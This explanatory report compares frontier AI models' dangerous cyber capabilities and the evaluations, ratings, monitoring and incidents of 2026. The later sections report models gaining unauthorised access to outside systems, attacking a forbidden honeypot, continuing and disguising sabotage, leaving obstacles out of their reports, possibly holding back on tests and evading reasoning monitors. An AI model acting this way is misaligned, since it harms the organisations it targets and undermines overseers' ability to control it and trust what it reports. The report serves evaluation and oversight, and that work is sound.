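A bigger problem was that the version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts and added software to help it recover from errors, but these faults may still explain why it was 17 points behind on software engineering. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. "On par" was therefore a fair description of the model they tested, but weak evidence about what customers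 could do with a version that worked properly.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since compared Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It used the standard formula from the theory of testing, with the same slope for every task, and converted the results to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

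DeepSeek's performance was similar to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. But by DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
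| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

On the first two tests, DeepSeek is about level with Opus 4.6. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report didn't feature, it is 14 to 17 points behind. CAISI took precautions that make its comparison more credible than the developer's. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result. It also used private tasks and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

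The eight-month figure is less useful for judging danger because it gives the five fields equal weight, so hacking counts for no more than mathematics. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges and limited each attempt to a weighted count of 1 million tokens. AISI found that larger token budgets can greatly improve results on long cyber tasks, so the test may understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with any of these models.

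CAISI's reports are also hard to compare with one another. In a December 2025 evaluation, CAISI measured how closely models' answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It warned against directly comparing the scores with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek, because it had since expanded the question set.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest example of a comparison that detected a jump. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those tasks test skills separately, so AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, to see whether a model could combine them. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person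 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to The Decoder. The advance looks abrupt when measured by finished attacks, but the average step counts show a large improvement over a model that could already get halfway. Both models could have scored higher with more tokens, because their performance was still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million.

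Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, because three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about 37% of the time.

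Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, provided better evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, but the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI's April finding about the model's limits was therefore out of date within about a month, although the model's name hadn't changed.

People had expected rapid progress in hacking. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But forecasts still underestimated the pace, and Mythos Preview exceeded both of the trends AISI had estimated.

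Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI notes. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as uniquely dangerous, but it does little to show that there was no jump, because two companies can reach a new level at about the same time. Later results also make it less likely that the jump was an isolated break in the trend. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a rapid advance since April, after two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation. AISI used different simulations in April and December, so these results don't give a rate of progress.

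### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical. It called Sol a meaningful step up but found that the model couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. By August, OpenAI's researchers had used a cybersecurity version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined the flaws to escape the browser's protective sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). The discovery doesn't necessarily contradict Sol's rating, because the Critical level concerns what a model can do without human help.

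On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

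OpenAI compared Astra with Sol as a baseline. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

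Critical is a fixed threshold, so a large lead over Sol can't show that Astra has reached it. Expert-led assessments provided the more relevant evidence. Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These abilities are serious, but they cover one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works without a person "guiding each step", which is a looser standard than no human intervention. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, since the rating brought stricter safeguards.

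Some outside support came in November, when OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra security training, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. The discovery therefore allows a comparison with those models, but only a rough one, because the earlier searches may have had smaller budgets and GPT-6 Cyber had special training. On the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

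### Anthropic's unreleased models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, Model 2 was the more capable, and staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

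Assessing models this early is useful because they can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses them. But outsiders can't run unreleased models, so they have to take Anthropic's word for the size of the improvement. A smaller improvement is only somewhat reassuring, because it starts from a higher level and could still take a model past a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic raised only one risk rating. It moved the risk of smaller harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its own models rather than the comparison.

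### GPT-6.2 and its outside testers

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what kind of work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. This is a rare public case of testing that stopped a release, and the stated reasons concerned the model's propensities rather than its capabilities.

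OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The company again rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could help build better AI.

Outside testers didn't agree on how much had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises their findings:

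| Tester | Field | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology | Slightly worse on the easier tests, slightly better on those for the Critical level |
| Sequitur Research | Biology | Large improvements |
| SecureBio | Biology | Some improvements and some losses |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | No improvement on GPT-6 Astra |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | At the frontier |

Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and held back. Different questions, tools or budgets could also explain the disagreement. OpenAI's results suggest that the model had made almost no progress in biology and Sequitur's suggest the opposite, so the conclusion of someone who read only one set would depend on which they read.

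OpenAI also compared how the two Astra models behaved. They performed similarly on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work. OpenAI would need to publish GPT-6.1's scores as well to show that it had fixed the problem.

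### An independent test in December 2026

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The models had no login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems.

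| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

The difference between Sol and the Astra models is much too large to be due to chance. Both Astra models succeeded on every run, so only time and cost distinguish them. At their median costs per run, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra.

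This test substantially supports OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI gave the models a goal and no further instructions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which resembles OpenAI's second condition for Critical.

But the simulation was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the network's router let the models make connections as if they were already inside, so they could skip part of the break-in. No security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. These flaws make it harder to say how the Astra models would fare against a real company. But if Sol faced the same conditions, the flaws don't explain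 why it failed and the Astra models succeeded.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up. But he warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

The government result arrived three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. It could help organisations decide how to protect themselves, but it came too late to affect the release decision.

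### Would comparisons have predicted the 2026 incidents?

Between July and September 2026, companies disclosed that models under test or in training had acted on real outside systems. In one case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. In late September, OpenAI said that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau.

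Capability comparisons gave some warning of the break-ins. By May, AISI had shown that models could finish long simulated attacks, and in June OpenAI reported that Sol was a meaningful step up in cybersecurity. An evaluator could have inferred from these results that the newest models might do real damage if they got out of a test environment. The results didn't show whether a model would try to get out, or whether the barriers around it would hold.

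OpenAI later built a test for the first of these questions. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included a honeypot, a tempting target in the surrounding security systems that they had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, Sol targeted the honeypot in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI had run this test on Sol before July, it would probably have noticed the problem. But nobody had written the test yet, so the risk remained unlisted until after an incident.

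Even with such a test, a comparison with earlier models might not have revealed the problem. If an older model had attacked the honeypot in 55% of tests, Sol's 56% would have looked like no material change, although both models would be unsafe to leave unattended. *Path to Astra* compares only Sol and Astra, so it doesn't show whether the tendency was new in Sol. According to SC Media, three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during the company's tests, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one new model. If several models share a fault, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, so evaluators need an absolute limit on how often the behaviour may occur.

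One earlier comparison of propensities did find a warning sign. AISI gave models a record in which they appeared to have already started sabotaging a task, then watched what they did next. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise it, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. But it didn't start sabotage without such a record, so this result alone would not have led evaluators to expect attacks on outside companies.

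Comparisons made just before release can also come too late. In these incidents, the models acted while companies were still training or testing them, possibly weeks before a release decision. Evaluators also often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so a capability test can be one of the riskiest situations a model is ever in. OpenAI says its retrospective tests indicate that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

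*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's new honeypot test. It argues that Astra might have recognised the test and that a model only pretending to be aligned could also pass it. OpenAI's evidence can't rule this out, so outsiders can't yet judge whether Astra's improvement over Sol is real.

A very low failure rate may also be too high when a company runs many copies of a model. In a version of the honeypot test without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the forbidden target 99.93% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack on the target in 1,000 independent runs would be about 50%. With safety instructions, the model avoided the target in every test.

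### What staged release, monitoring and incident reports added

Staged release can limit the harm from a mistaken comparison, but only if the stages last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is little time to discover an unexpected ability. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work more tightly, at first giving that access only to a small group of testers.

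OpenAI relied more on safeguards for everyone else. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to get round its cybersecurity rules, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including software that looks for misuse across several conversations.

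Monitoring can catch behaviour that no test anticipated. OpenAI began monitoring every external use that involved tools with the release of Astra, which it says takes a significant amount of computing. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model appears to go beyond what the user authorised. Monitoring covers far more situations than a benchmark, including ones with no sign that the model is being tested.

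Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Evaluators should therefore compare monitorability as well as capabilities, because a new model that is no more capable than the old one could still be more dangerous if its monitors catch half as much misbehaviour.

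Incident reports have probably changed company practice more than any benchmark result in this period. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and built the honeypot test. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems again and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

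These reports are still an unreliable way to compare models. A company that monitors closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so its models may look more dangerous. To compare two models, evaluators would need to know how many tasks each one did, what access it had and what share of incidents its monitors caught. Suppose an old model causes 10 incidents in a million tasks and its monitors catch 8. If a new model causes 20 in the same number of tasks but its monitors catch only 6, the reports will show fewer incidents even though the actual number has doubled.
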